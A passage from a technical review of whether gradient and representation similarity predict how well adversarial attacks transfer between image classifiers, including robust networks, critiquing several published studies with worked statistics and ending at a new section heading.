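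Pairs of classifiers with a higher average cosine had more similar perturbations, and attacks transferred between them came closer to causing as many errors as white-box attacks on the same target. Both correlations were statistically significant.

The correlation with similar perturbations is weak evidence, because it is nearly true by definition. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation against a linear classifier points along its gradient, apart from the limits on pixel values. Six of the ten classifiers were linear, so for 36 of the 100 pairs the similarity score and the similarity between perturbations are almost the same quantity. The correlation with errors is more informative, since it involves actual mistakes and accounts for the target's own weakness. But the linear pairs help this correlation too, because they have no curvature to weaken the local linear argument.

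The cosine doesn't account for the length of a target's gradients. In the experiment, the simpler version of each kind of classifier had shorter gradients and was harder to fool. But this link between gradient length and vulnerability didn't hold across kinds. The complex logistic regression had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable classifier, so gradient length can't be used as a general correction for how weak a target is.

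The simpler versions were also better surrogates on average. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the lower variability of their loss. They measure variability by retraining a surrogate on ten different training sets and computing the variance of its loss at the attacked picture. If the loss changes a lot from one training set to the next, an attack tends to end at a peak in the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share. Attacks from surrogates with more variable losses did transfer less. Simple surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it.

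A second experiment, on Android malware, gave the same main findings. Each app was represented by 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any.

Both experiments included random forests as targets. A random forest combines many decision trees and has no gradient, so the cosine is undefined for it, and an evaluator could learn how well attacks transfer to it only by running them. Attacks built on other classifiers fooled the forests easily on digits. One tree classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware the forests were much more robust, because an attack that changes only a few features seldom affects every tree.

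Adam and Speciel looked for a similar relationship in ensembles of three neural networks, using their gradient diversity rating, the share of directions that lower every member's confidence. They counted an attack as successful only if all three members returned the same wrong label. They also divided this success rate by the product of the members' individual success rates, which gives a ratio of about 1 if the members fail independently. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to have lower success rates and lower ratios.

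The trend is visible in their plots, but they report no correlation coefficient. On each of the two datasets, they trained five ensembles, three with a penalty on gradient similarity, and formed more ensembles by mixing the members. Nine of the fifteen networks for each dataset had therefore been through diversity training, which may have changed more than the angles between their gradients, so the trend may not hold for ordinary classifiers. They attacked 10,000 images with a single-step method but only 500 with PGD and a momentum attack, and the results from the smaller sample were noisier.

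Dividing by the product also makes results for strong attacks hard to interpret. If an attack fools each of three networks on half the pictures, the ratio can be as high as 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. If it fools each on 95%, the ratio cannot exceed 0.95 / 0.857, or about 1.1, even if the networks are identical. This may be one reason the trend was clearest at small budgets.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

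The best-known evidence against the cosine comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which compared five ImageNet networks (three sizes of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 images that all five labelled correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. Yet between 61% and 95% of the adversarial examples built on one network fooled another.

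The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 colour scale, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows no value to change by more than 8. Some of the errors therefore came from damage that would have caused errors in any classifier. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33% of images, depending on the network. Perturbation size alone doesn't explain most of the transfer, so the direction mattered even though the cosines were tiny.

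When Liu and colleagues used a version of the attack that made smaller changes, typically 1.2 to 1.6 levels, it still fooled its own surrogate every time but fooled the other networks on at most 16% of images.

Published figures for the ten pairs formed by five networks suggest that cosine similarity predicts transfer better than its reputation implies. The table below groups the pairs by cosine similarity and averages transfer over both directions. The last column covers a targeted attack with large perturbations, and counts an image if the attacker's chosen label was among the target network's five most confident answers.

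| Average cosine | Pairs | Transfer, small perturbations | Transfer, large perturbations | Chosen label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 15.0% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 9.8% | 79.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 8.9% | 82.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.0% | 74.7% | 1.5% |

Across the ten pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer is 0.84 at the small perturbation budget, 0.60 at the large one, and 0.97 for the targeted attack. Cosine similarity therefore ranked the pairs fairly well, and better at the small budget, as the local linear argument would predict. But it could not predict the transfer rate itself, since a cosine of 0.02 went with a rate of 9% at one budget and 82% at the other.

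Ten pairs are too few to establish whether cosine similarity predicts transfer, especially with cosines rounded to two decimals. The three pairs with the highest cosines are also the three pairs of ResNets. Anyone could have guessed from the networks' names that the ResNets were the most alike, so the cosine may add little. It was also a poor predictor for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had a cosine of only 0.02 but the highest transfer of any pair at the large budget (88%).

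Gradients this close to orthogonal still allow a surprising amount of transfer. A single large step along the clean gradient, about the same size as the multi-step attack, transferred on 75% to 93% of images. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that an attack takes many steps and soon leaves the region where the clean gradient matters.

A large perturbation budget may partly explain why attacks transfer between networks whose gradients have a low cosine similarity. If two networks have equally long gradients and equally wide margins, a step along the surrogate's gradient must be 1/c times as long as a white-box step to have the same effect on the target, where c is the cosine. That is 25 times as long for a cosine of 0.04 and 100 times for 0.01. White-box attacks on ImageNet networks need such small steps that a large budget may come close to these multiples. Liu and colleagues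 also found that the networks' decision boundaries aligned well, and they offer this as a partial explanation, since boundaries can align at a distance from the image even when the gradients at the image do not.

### When a better surrogate is a less similar one

Transfer can also increase when cosine similarity does not. Earlier work examined separately how smoothness and gradient similarity relate to transfer. Zhang and colleagues, who study how to choose a surrogate, consider the two together because a training method that improves one may harm the other.

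One explanation for why a little adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate is a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. The training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of an ordinary target, which hurts transfer. With mild training, the benefit of smoothness can be larger than the harm from reduced similarity.

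Plotting transfer against similarity can mislead when the surrogates differ in smoothness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary surrogate has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with a target and its attacks transfer on 25% of pictures, while a mildly robust surrogate has a similarity of 0.15 and its attacks transfer on 40%. A plot with many such pairs would show transfer falling as similarity rises, even if transfer rose with similarity among surrogates of equal smoothness.

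An evaluator who measured only similarity could also make the opposite error, crediting similarity for better transfer that smoothness had caused. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes surrogates trained to agree more closely with another model. Attacks made with these surrogates transferred better, but the surrogates' loss surfaces had also become flatter. Their loss gradients were smaller on clean images, noisy images and especially images altered by PGD. The paper attributes the better transfer to this flattening.

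### Similarity of internal representations

Gradients are not the only basis for a score. Representation similarity compares two networks' internal activations on the same pictures, and a popular measure of it is centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, an evaluator runs n pictures through both networks and records the activations at one chosen layer of each. For the first network, the evaluator fills an n × n table K, in which Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the activations for pictures i and j. This table describes which pictures the layer treats as alike. The second network gives a table L in the same way. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero,

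CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

This is the cosine between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if both layers arrange the pictures the same way, up to an overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The layers can have different numbers of units, since both tables are n × n.

CKA compares classifiers only on the inputs that the evaluator supplies, which is a weakness when it is used to predict attacks. If real inputs vary only in x₁, the functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from the discussion of local independence have a CKA of 1, but an attacker who changes x₂ moves their outputs in opposite directions.

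Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CKA predicts transfer, using 20 ordinary convolutional networks and 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately. The networks form 190 pairs, or 380 when the direction of transfer matters. Klause and Bunzel summarised each pair by its average CKA over layers. They also tried averaging only over layers at similar depths, which separated the families of networks more clearly.

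They then computed four kinds of correlation between similarity and transfer, separately for each attack and each source network. No attack showed a consistent relationship. Some source networks, including AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, seemed to show one, but the ResNets and RegNets did not. Plots of the stronger correlations revealed no pattern. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates for black-box attacks.

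With 20 sources and 14 attacks, there are 280 correlations, each based on 19 targets. Even if similarity had no effect, about 14 of them would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Klause and Bunzel also took the absolute value of each correlation, so a negative correlation, where more similar networks shared fewer failures, would count as evidence that similarity predicts transfer.

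However, the similarity scores and most of the transfer rates varied little, which limits what the data can show about whether one predicts the other. The CKA scores averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Eight of the fourteen attacks transferred at average rates of 92% or more, with almost no variation between networks. These rates are higher than the 87% that attacks achieved on the networks they were built against, which is odd and casts doubt on whether the counts mainly reflect weaknesses shared by particular pairs.

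The most positive result came from a decision tree, which predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs. Klause and Bunzel gave it the similarity score for each pair of networks and the number of layers in each network. They trained it on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. For black-box attacks, its mean squared error was at least 95% lower than the error from always guessing the average transfer rate. For Carlini and Wagner attacks, a family of white-box attacks, the reduction was at least 94%. A tree trained on all attacks together did slightly worse than guessing the average for one version of the attacks and 25% worse for the other.

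The good results don't show that similarity predicts transfer, because a tree without the similarity scores might have done just as well. The number of layers is probably enough for the tree to identify the target network, and some targets are easier to fool than others. The average success rate was 68% against SqueezeNet and 87% against the largest RegNet. Under a random split, about 15 of the 19 pairs with a given target end up in the training data, so the tree can learn how easily that target is fooled and use that to predict the rest.

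### A reversal among models of motion vision

*FlyHack*, the study of fly-vision models, provides newer evidence on gradients. It compares 50 of those models and six ordinary convolutional networks, two of each of three sizes. All 56 estimate which way stripes are moving in short films. They are not classifiers and had no adversarial training. An attack succeeds if it changes the estimated direction by more than 90 degrees.

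The study measured transfer between every pair of models at two levels of contrast and for two directions of motion, using two kinds of ℓ∞ budget. The minimal budget was the smallest at which the attack fooled its own source model, so it varied by source. The fixed budget was the same for all sources at a given contrast.

| Source and target | Average cosine | Transfer at minimal budget | Transfer at fixed budget |
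|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model to fly model | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Convolutional, same size | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional, different size | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Fly model to convolutional | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional to fly model | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The fly models have more similar gradients than convolutional networks of the same size. At the fixed budget they also share more failures, as expected from their higher cosine similarity, but at the minimal budget they share fewer. An evaluator could therefore report either result by choosing how to set the budget.

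The reversal is uncertain. The rates for convolutional networks of the same size are based on 24 outcomes, so 0.29 is 7 successes and 0.50 is 12, and each rate has a standard error of nearly 0.1. The gap is about one standard error at the fixed budget and about one and a half at the minimal budget, so neither ranking is well established. The study treats these rates as descriptive.

The last two rows include many more pairs, so they support a firmer conclusion. The cosine is the same in both directions, but at the fixed budget, attacks from fly models fool convolutional networks almost twice as often as attacks from convolutional networks fool fly models. No symmetric score can predict this difference. It probably arises partly because the fly models needed larger perturbations than the smallest convolutional networks even under direct attack.

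These are also averages over whole families, so they don't show whether the pairs of fly models with the highest cosines shared the most failures. Checking that would be a more direct test, and 50 models would provide plenty of pairs.

### What a fair test needs

A convincing test would have to separate the effect of similarity from several other things that make attacks transfer. The target's own weakness is the most important of these. If one classifier is easy to fool, attacks transfer to it from everywhere, whatever the similarity scores. The normalised transfer rate corrects for this only in part. An alternative is to let the data estimate how strong each surrogate is and how weak each target is:

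Tᵢⱼ = a + uᵢ + vⱼ + b · Sᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the transfer rate from surrogate i to target j, Sᵢⱼ is their similarity, uᵢ measures how well attacks from i transfer in general, and vⱼ measures how easily attacks fool j. The constant a sets the overall level. If b, the coefficient on Sᵢⱼ, is close to zero, similarity adds no useful information beyond which surrogates are strong and which targets are weak. Including uᵢ would also reduce the problem that Zhang and colleagues' trade-off creates, because uᵢ accounts for the average effect of a surrogate's smoothness.

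The evaluator should compute similarity on one set of pictures and transfer on another. Otherwise, quirks of a small sample can affect both numbers and create a correlation that disappears on new pictures. Neither set should include training pictures, because the cosine is unreliable on them.

Pairs that share a network are not independent evidence. Twenty networks give 190 pairs, and one unusual network affects 19 of them. An ordinary significance test treats the pairs as independent, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. A better method is to keep the table of transfer rates fixed, shuffle the names of the networks in the table of similarity scores, and recompute the correlation after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

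The five networks of Liu and colleagues can be shuffled in only 120 ways. For their targeted attack, two of these arrangements give a correlation of at least the observed 0.97: the real one and one that swaps two of the ResNets. The p-value is therefore 2/120, or about 0.017. No result from these networks could have given a lower p-value, because that swap never changes the rounded cosines.

The test should also check predictions of transfer for models that were not used to fit the predictor, since an operator's new classifier would be such a model. This requires holding out whole networks, whereas Klause and Bunzel held out individual pairs. The predictions are useful only if they are more accurate than simpler ones, such as assuming that networks of the same family fail together.

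The correlations above come from ordinary networks, simple classifiers and models of motion vision, not from pairs of adversarially trained classifiers. The cosine may predict transfer better for robust pairs, because their losses are smoother and their gradients less noisy. But a test on robust pairs would need more pictures, because attacks fool robust classifiers less often. Wang and colleagues' white-box attack at 4/255, for example, fooled their robust ResNet-50 on only about 161 of 500 pictures. With 161 pictures, a normalised transfer rate of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.03, so an evaluator could not reliably tell it from 0.25.

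## Whether adversarially robust classifiers fail alike

Most of the evidence on similarity and transfer comes from ordinary networks, but there is reason to expect robust ones to be more alike. An ordinary network can use any pattern that goes with the right label in the training pictures, including faint textures that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on patterns that are so easily reversed. If few other patterns remain, separately trained networks may all come to depend on the same ones, such as the outline of an animal's body, and a perturbation that disturbs those would fool them all. The argument isn't conclusive, because networks that depend on the same patterns can still weigh them differently.

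### Which features robust networks use

A feature is a pattern that a network responds to. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) compares the features of different networks using image inversion. The experimenter takes two pictures of different classes, such as a dog and a fish, and changes the fish picture in small steps until the network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to the dog picture. The changed picture then contains the dog features that this network uses, without other features that tend to appear alongside them in photographs. If a second network also responds to the changed picture as it does to the dog picture, the two networks probably use the same features.

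By this test, convolutional networks with different architectures, all trained on ImageNet, were much less alike than earlier comparisons had suggested. But Jones and colleagues found that the networks' similarity increased with robustness. In the blog post *a better index of similarity*, Jones adds that as an architecture becomes more robust, it becomes more similar to every other architecture, robust or not.

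Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, applied a related test to CIFAR-10. They started from random pixels and changed them until a reference network represented the result almost exactly like a real picture. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similarly a second network represented the real pictures and their substitutes. For two standard ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the scores were 0.56 and 0.61, depending on which network was the reference. For two adversarially trained ones, they were 0.93 and 0.94. An ordinary CKA comparison on unaltered pictures did not show this gap, giving 0.97 for the standard pair and 0.94 for the robust pair.

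Nanda and colleagues then searched for the worst substitutes, inputs that the reference network represents like the original but the second network represents as differently as possible. The scores fell below 0.1 for both pairs. So even when one robust network represents two inputs alike, another robust network of the same design can represent them very differently. The search didn't limit the size of the perturbations, so it doesn't show that small ones can have this effect. It also covered only inputs that affect one network and not the other, which leaves open how many would fool both.

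Attacks provide more direct evidence. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used ResNet-50 networks as surrogates, each adversarially trained with a different ℓ2 budget. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and counted an attack as successful only if the target returned the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The table shows success rates against four standard targets. The last, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions.

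| Surrogate's training budget | VGG16 | ResNet-50 V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Training the surrogate with a budget of 0.1 gives it very little robustness, but it made attacks built on the surrogate far more successful against all four targets. Further training raised the success rate against the two transformers, ViT and CLIP, but lowered it against the convolutional networks.

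To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered pictures so that the surrogate's last internal layer would respond as it would to a different picture. They then tested whether the target responded the same way, by measuring the cosine between its responses to the altered picture and to the picture being imitated. With VGG16 as the target, the average cosine was 0.33 for a standard surrogate, 0.53 for one trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 for one trained with a budget of 5. They conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every standard network they tested, and suggest that very robust networks make no use of many features that standard networks use.

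The decline at high training budgets seems to conflict with Jones's finding that similarity keeps rising. The perturbation limit may explain some of the difference. A very robust surrogate is hard to influence, so a perturbation of 16/255 may be too small to have the intended effect even on the surrogate. In that case, the target's response would be weak evidence about shared features.

When Springer and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained targets, perturbations from standard surrogates failed to transfer, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. These results are better evidence for convergence than those for standard targets. Beyond a certain training budget, success kept rising against robust targets while it fell against standard ones, and the surrogate's growing resemblance to robust networks can explain both trends. Work by Zhang and colleagues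 suggests that greater smoothness could make a robust surrogate more effective against every kind of target, but that wouldn't explain the fall against standard ones.

### Attacks between adversarially trained networks

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, set out to test this on a larger scale. They adversarially trained networks of 36 architectures with the same fast method and a perturbation budget of 2/255. They measured transfer on a subset, using four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. Their attack was momentum integrated gradients, which averages the surrogate's gradients along a path from a black image to the picture and was designed to transfer between architectures. They ran it on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

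The table averages the results over all 32 pairs in each group. The last column is the fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

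Robust targets withstood most attacks from standard surrogates but few from robust ones. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives networks similar features and therefore a shared vulnerability. They also point out that attacks from robust surrogates left robust targets with lower accuracy than standard targets. This comparison overstates the effect, because the robust targets started with lower accuracy and the attacks reduced the accuracy of both kinds of target by between 51 and 52 percentage points. The robust targets did lose a larger share of their initial accuracy, 80% against 66%, so there is still some sign that attacks from robust surrogates work especially well on robust targets.

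A bigger problem is that the attack budget, 16/255, was eight times the one used in training. A white-box PGD attack at only 5/255 left the eight robust targets with between 6% and 13% accuracy, so at 16/255 it would probably leave almost nothing. The experiment shows that robust networks tend to fail together once an attack goes well beyond what they were trained for. It provides less evidence about the weaknesses that remain within the training budget, which are the ones that matter for judging a defence against the attacks it was trained to resist.

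Architecture still affected how well attacks transferred among the robust networks. Average accuracy was 9.0% under attacks from one convolutional network on another, 19.3% under attacks from convolutional networks on the transformer, and 23.8% under attacks from the transformer on convolutional networks. Every robust network had the same training method and budget, so the results can't show whether different kinds of adversarial training lead to the same weaknesses.

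To explain the transfer, Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients to show which parts of a picture affected a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while a standard one responded to feather texture and patches of background. This fits the idea that robust networks depend on the same large features, but a few examples can't establish this for all the architectures.

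### Sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues used their sensitivity maps to measure the similarity between robust classifiers directly. Because these maps reduce every gradient value to +1, −1 or 0, the cosine between two of them works out as

similarity = (matching signs − opposite signs) / √(n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of nonzero entries in each map, and the numerator counts only places where both maps are nonzero. Wang and colleagues average the result over 100 pictures.

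They prefer this to the cosine between raw gradients because they care more about which parts of the image an attacker can use than about the exact size of the gradient there. The maps drop the areas where a robust classifier's gradient is close to zero and weight the remaining values equally.

A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Take an input of four values and two classifiers with gradients

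g₁ = (0.02, −0.000002, 0.0003, −0.01)

g₂ = (0.0001, 0.05, 0.002, −0.0004)

The maps are (+1, 0, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1). Three signs match and none are opposite, so their similarity is 3/√12, or 0.87. The cosine between the raw gradients is only 0.006, because each classifier's gradient is largest where the other's is very small.

Neither number predicts what an attack would do here. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a sign step built on the second classifier raises the first one's loss by almost 100% of its maximum increase. A sign step built on the first classifier lowers the second one's loss by an amount equal to 90% of its maximum increase, because the tiny negative value in g₁ makes the step move the second input value the wrong way. Attacks can therefore transfer in one direction and fail completely in the other, even when map similarity is high.

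Among real classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that map similarity was near zero for pairs of standard classifiers and for a standard classifier paired with a robust one, but positive for every pair of robust classifiers, even across architectures. The maps of two robust classifiers must therefore agree in sign more often than they conflict, not just cover the same part of a picture. Two maps that covered the same cat's face with unrelated signs would have a similarity of about zero.

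The normalised transfer rate was also higher within the robust group than outside it. However, there were only four robust classifiers, and so only six robust pairs. The comparison shows that robust pairs differ from other pairs on both measures, which could also be predicted from how the classifiers were trained. To show that the maps add information beyond the training method, the robust pairs with the most similar maps would also need to have the highest transfer rates.

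### How much one breach exposes

The results for the four robust classifiers bear on the claim in Wang and colleagues' title that one breach exposes the family. The table shows how often PGD perturbations built on each surrogate fooled each target at 4/255, with the normalised transfer rate in brackets. Bold figures are white-box success rates.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
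|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2%** | 1.4% (0.10) | 8.4% (0.20) | 3.6% (0.11) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% (0.21) | **14.2%** | 7.4% (0.18) | 5.0% (0.15) |
| ViT-B | 7.4% (0.23) | 1.6% (0.11) | **42.0%** | 5.4% (0.17) |
| Swin-B | 7.0% (0.22) | 2.2% (0.15) | 13.6% (0.32) | **32.4%** |

The average transfer rate was 5.8%, or about 29 of the 500 pictures, and the average normalised rate was 0.18. An attacker with one robust surrogate therefore succeeded about a fifth as often as one with full access to the target.

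Robust classifiers share weaknesses that attacks built on standard classifiers rarely exploit. Perturbations built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of pictures, while those built on the other robust classifiers fooled it on about 7%. This gap is too large to be explained by test pictures so close to a decision boundary that almost any change would cause an error, though there may be some.

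Perturbations that fool one robust classifier do not generally fool the others. The table gives an upper limit on the share that do. Perturbations built on the robust ResNet-50 fooled it on 32.2% of pictures and fooled ViT-B on 8.4%. Even if every perturbation that fooled ViT-B also fooled ResNet-50, only 26% of those that fooled ResNet-50 would have transferred. Across the twelve combinations of surrogate and target, this upper limit averages 23% and never exceeds 52%.

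ConvNeXt-B was the hardest of the four networks to fool, both directly and by transfer. Attacks built on the other three fooled it on 7 to 11 of 500 pictures. The highest normalised rate was from Swin-B to ViT-B, and each of these two was the other's most effective surrogate. Besides robustness, similar architecture and training could explain some of this overlap, since both are transformers from the same earlier study of how to adversarially train transformers. The individual rates are also uncertain because the counts are small. The normalised rate of 0.10, for example, comes from 7 transferred successes against 71 white-box ones.

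Wang and colleagues also note that PGD transferred about as well as OPS, the attack designed for transfer, which averaged 5.9%. They argue that if a simple attack does as well as a sophisticated one, the transfer must come from similarity between the classifiers. But OPS was a poor attack on robust surrogates. When built on the robust Swin-B, it fooled that same network on only 8.4% of pictures, compared with 32.4% for PGD. The averages might therefore be similar only because OPS, which its designers developed on standard networks, works badly in this setting. At 16/255, where OPS worked better, it transferred on 48.5% of pictures, compared with 37.2% for PGD.

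The results at the larger budget also weaken the case for a vulnerability specific to robust classifiers, because perturbations from a robust surrogate transferred better to standard classifiers than to robust ones. At 16/255, perturbations from the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B on 36% of pictures on average, for a normalised rate of 0.43. They fooled the standard versions of those three architectures on 73%, for a normalised rate of at least 0.73, since a white-box attack can succeed on at most 100% of pictures. In the only comparison available at 4/255, perturbations from the robust ResNet-50 transferred better to the other robust classifiers, with normalised rates between 0.10 and 0.20, than to its standard counterpart, with a rate of 0.06.

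Wang and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 80.4% at 4/255 for defences that clean up a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Their slogan fits those defences far better than it fits robust classifiers.

Robust image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into numbers for a language model, fall between the two. Wang and colleagues tested three with the same architecture, all connected to the same language model. At 4/255, the normalised rates between them ranged from 0.43 to 0.91. Raw rates were low, at most 11.8%, because direct attacks on these systems seldom succeeded either. An operator gains much less from swapping one such encoder for another than from swapping between the robust classifiers in the table.

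All these rates are lower bounds, since the classifier attack took only ten steps and used a single surrogate. A real attacker could probably do better by combining several public robust classifiers. On present evidence, though, keeping a robust classifier private still protects it considerably if it has its own architecture, at least at small budgets.

### Where robust networks disagree

The strongest evidence against full convergence comes from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025). The paper tested the hypothesis of Jones and colleagues on more datasets and with more measures, and also compared the labels that the networks predicted. Its ImageNet networks covered seven convolutional architectures, with ℓ2 training budgets from 0 to 3. On ordinary images, the networks' labels agreed less as the training budget rose, whereas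 they should have agreed more if robustness made networks alike in every respect.

Part of this fall occurs because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and two networks that are wrong more often have more chances to disagree. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had clean accuracies of 69.8% and 75.8% with standard training, but 53.1% and 62.8% with a training budget of 3. If their mistakes were independent and their wrong labels never matched, the two would agree on 53% of pictures with standard training and 33% with adversarial training. Agreement can therefore fall even as networks become more alike, a problem that Cohen's kappa corrects.

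Klabunde and colleagues consider this objection in an appendix, where they compare the observed agreement with the lowest and highest values that the networks' accuracies allow. They find that agreement moves closer to the top of this range as robustness increases, but give this little weight because the lowest possible agreement would require an unlikely arrangement of mistakes. They also point out that agreement is well below its maximum, so the robust networks disagree more than their accuracies require. Both points are sound, and robust networks are far from interchangeable, but the fall in raw agreement doesn't show that robust training makes them less alike.

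The results for internal representations depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, CKA and three other measures all showed similarity rising with robustness, as Jones and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a statistically significant rise for ordinary pictures, the one that compares which pictures each network places closest together.

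The failure to replicate on these datasets is somewhat weaker evidence against a trend than it sounds. The ImageNet subset comparison used only four architectures, giving six pairs at each training budget. On CIFAR-10, the networks with the largest training budget had clean accuracies ranging from 57% to 86%, so differences in how well training worked may have hidden a trend.

On inverted images, more robust networks had more similar representations across all three datasets, and their predicted labels also agreed more on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. So the more robust networks used more similar features, even where their representations of ordinary images showed no clear trend.

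Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements on ImageNet to the final layer, which turns the internal representation into a label. They removed this layer from the most robust networks, trained a new one on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and left the rest unchanged. The new versions agreed with one another more than the original robust networks did, and more than standard networks did, except for some pairs involving ResNet-18. Agreement rose even though the new layers were less accurate, which would normally lower it.

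They suggest that the original final layers had too little time to converge, because the layers below them settle late in training. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the new layers were also trained without adversarial examples and with different settings from the old ones. But it does show that networks can disagree about labels while representing pictures in much the same way.

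### How both findings can be true

Two classifiers' agreement on ordinary pictures can fall while their shared sensitivity to attack rises, and vice versa. Suppose both classifiers compute the same score between 0 and 1 for each picture. Classifier A answers "dog" when the score is above 0.4, and classifier B when it is above 0.6. They disagree about every picture scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, but any change to a picture affects both scores identically, so the same perturbations push both classifiers towards a mistake.

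If a picture of a cat has a score of 0.3, an attacker who raises the score to 0.5 fools A but not B, while one who raises it to 0.65 fools both. Every perturbation of this picture that fools B also fools A. The different thresholds therefore protect B from some attacks built on A, but only until the attacker raises the score a little further. The final layers in Klabunde and colleagues' robust networks may differ in a similar way, although the researchers did not test attacks between the networks.

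The reverse is also possible. The two classifiers on the number line agreed on the unaltered input but had no common perturbation.

The studies also use different pictures. Wang and colleagues use only correctly classified pictures, a rule that would remove those on which Klabunde and colleagues found disagreements. Both sets of results are consistent with partial convergence, in which robust networks learn similar features but place the boundaries between labels differently. Partial convergence would also explain why transfer between robust classifiers at 4/255 is well above the rate from standard surrogates but still far below the white-box rate.

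### When the picture itself has changed

Two classifiers can fail on the same adversarial example without sharing a flaw. Their answers count as errors only because the evaluator assumes that the original label is still correct. If a perturbation has made a cat look partly like a dog, a person might hesitate too, and classifiers that answer "dog" may be giving a reasonable answer. Bartoldson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that some of the images that fool robust classifiers have become ambiguous to people as well.

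This confound is more likely to affect robust classifiers than standard ones. An attacker can fool a standard classifier with faint noise that doesn't change the picture's content. If robust classifiers depend on large features such as heads and bodies, an attack on them has to alter those features, so it is more likely to change what a person sees. Better defences could therefore appear to share more failures only because a larger proportion of their remaining failures are on pictures with no clear right answer.

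Suppose that separate attacks fool each of two robust classifiers on 30 of 100 pictures, and that both attacks succeed on 18 of them. Kappa is 0.43, which suggests a substantial shared weakness. But suppose also that people can no longer identify the altered versions of 10 of those 18 pictures. Without those 10, each classifier fails on 20 of the remaining 90 pictures, both fail on 8, and kappa falls to 0.23. The classifiers still fail together more often than expected by chance, but about half of the apparent similarity came from pictures that people could not identify either.

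Targeted attacks, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a control for general damage, don't solve this problem. A perturbation that adds real dog features would make two classifiers both answer "dog", and so would count as especially strong evidence of a shared flaw. A better control is to show the altered pictures to people who haven't seen the originals and discard any picture that most of them put in a different class from the original.

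At a budget as small as 4/255, few perturbations of an ImageNet photograph are likely to change what a person sees, so ambiguity probably explains little of the 5.8% average for robust classifiers. Ambiguity could explain more of the 37.2% average at 16/255, and more of the high transfer that Awad and colleagues found between robust networks at that budget.

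## Whether training for low similarity makes an ensemble harder to fool

Separately trained robust classifiers still share some failures, so an operator who wants classifiers that fail on different perturbations may have to train them for it. The gradient cosine is an obvious training target, and Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty on it protected ensembles against the black-box attacks of 2019. But training can lower some similarity scores without changing what they were supposed to measure, and an ensemble that resists transferred attacks may still be fooled by an attacker with full access to it.

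### Making the wrong answers differ

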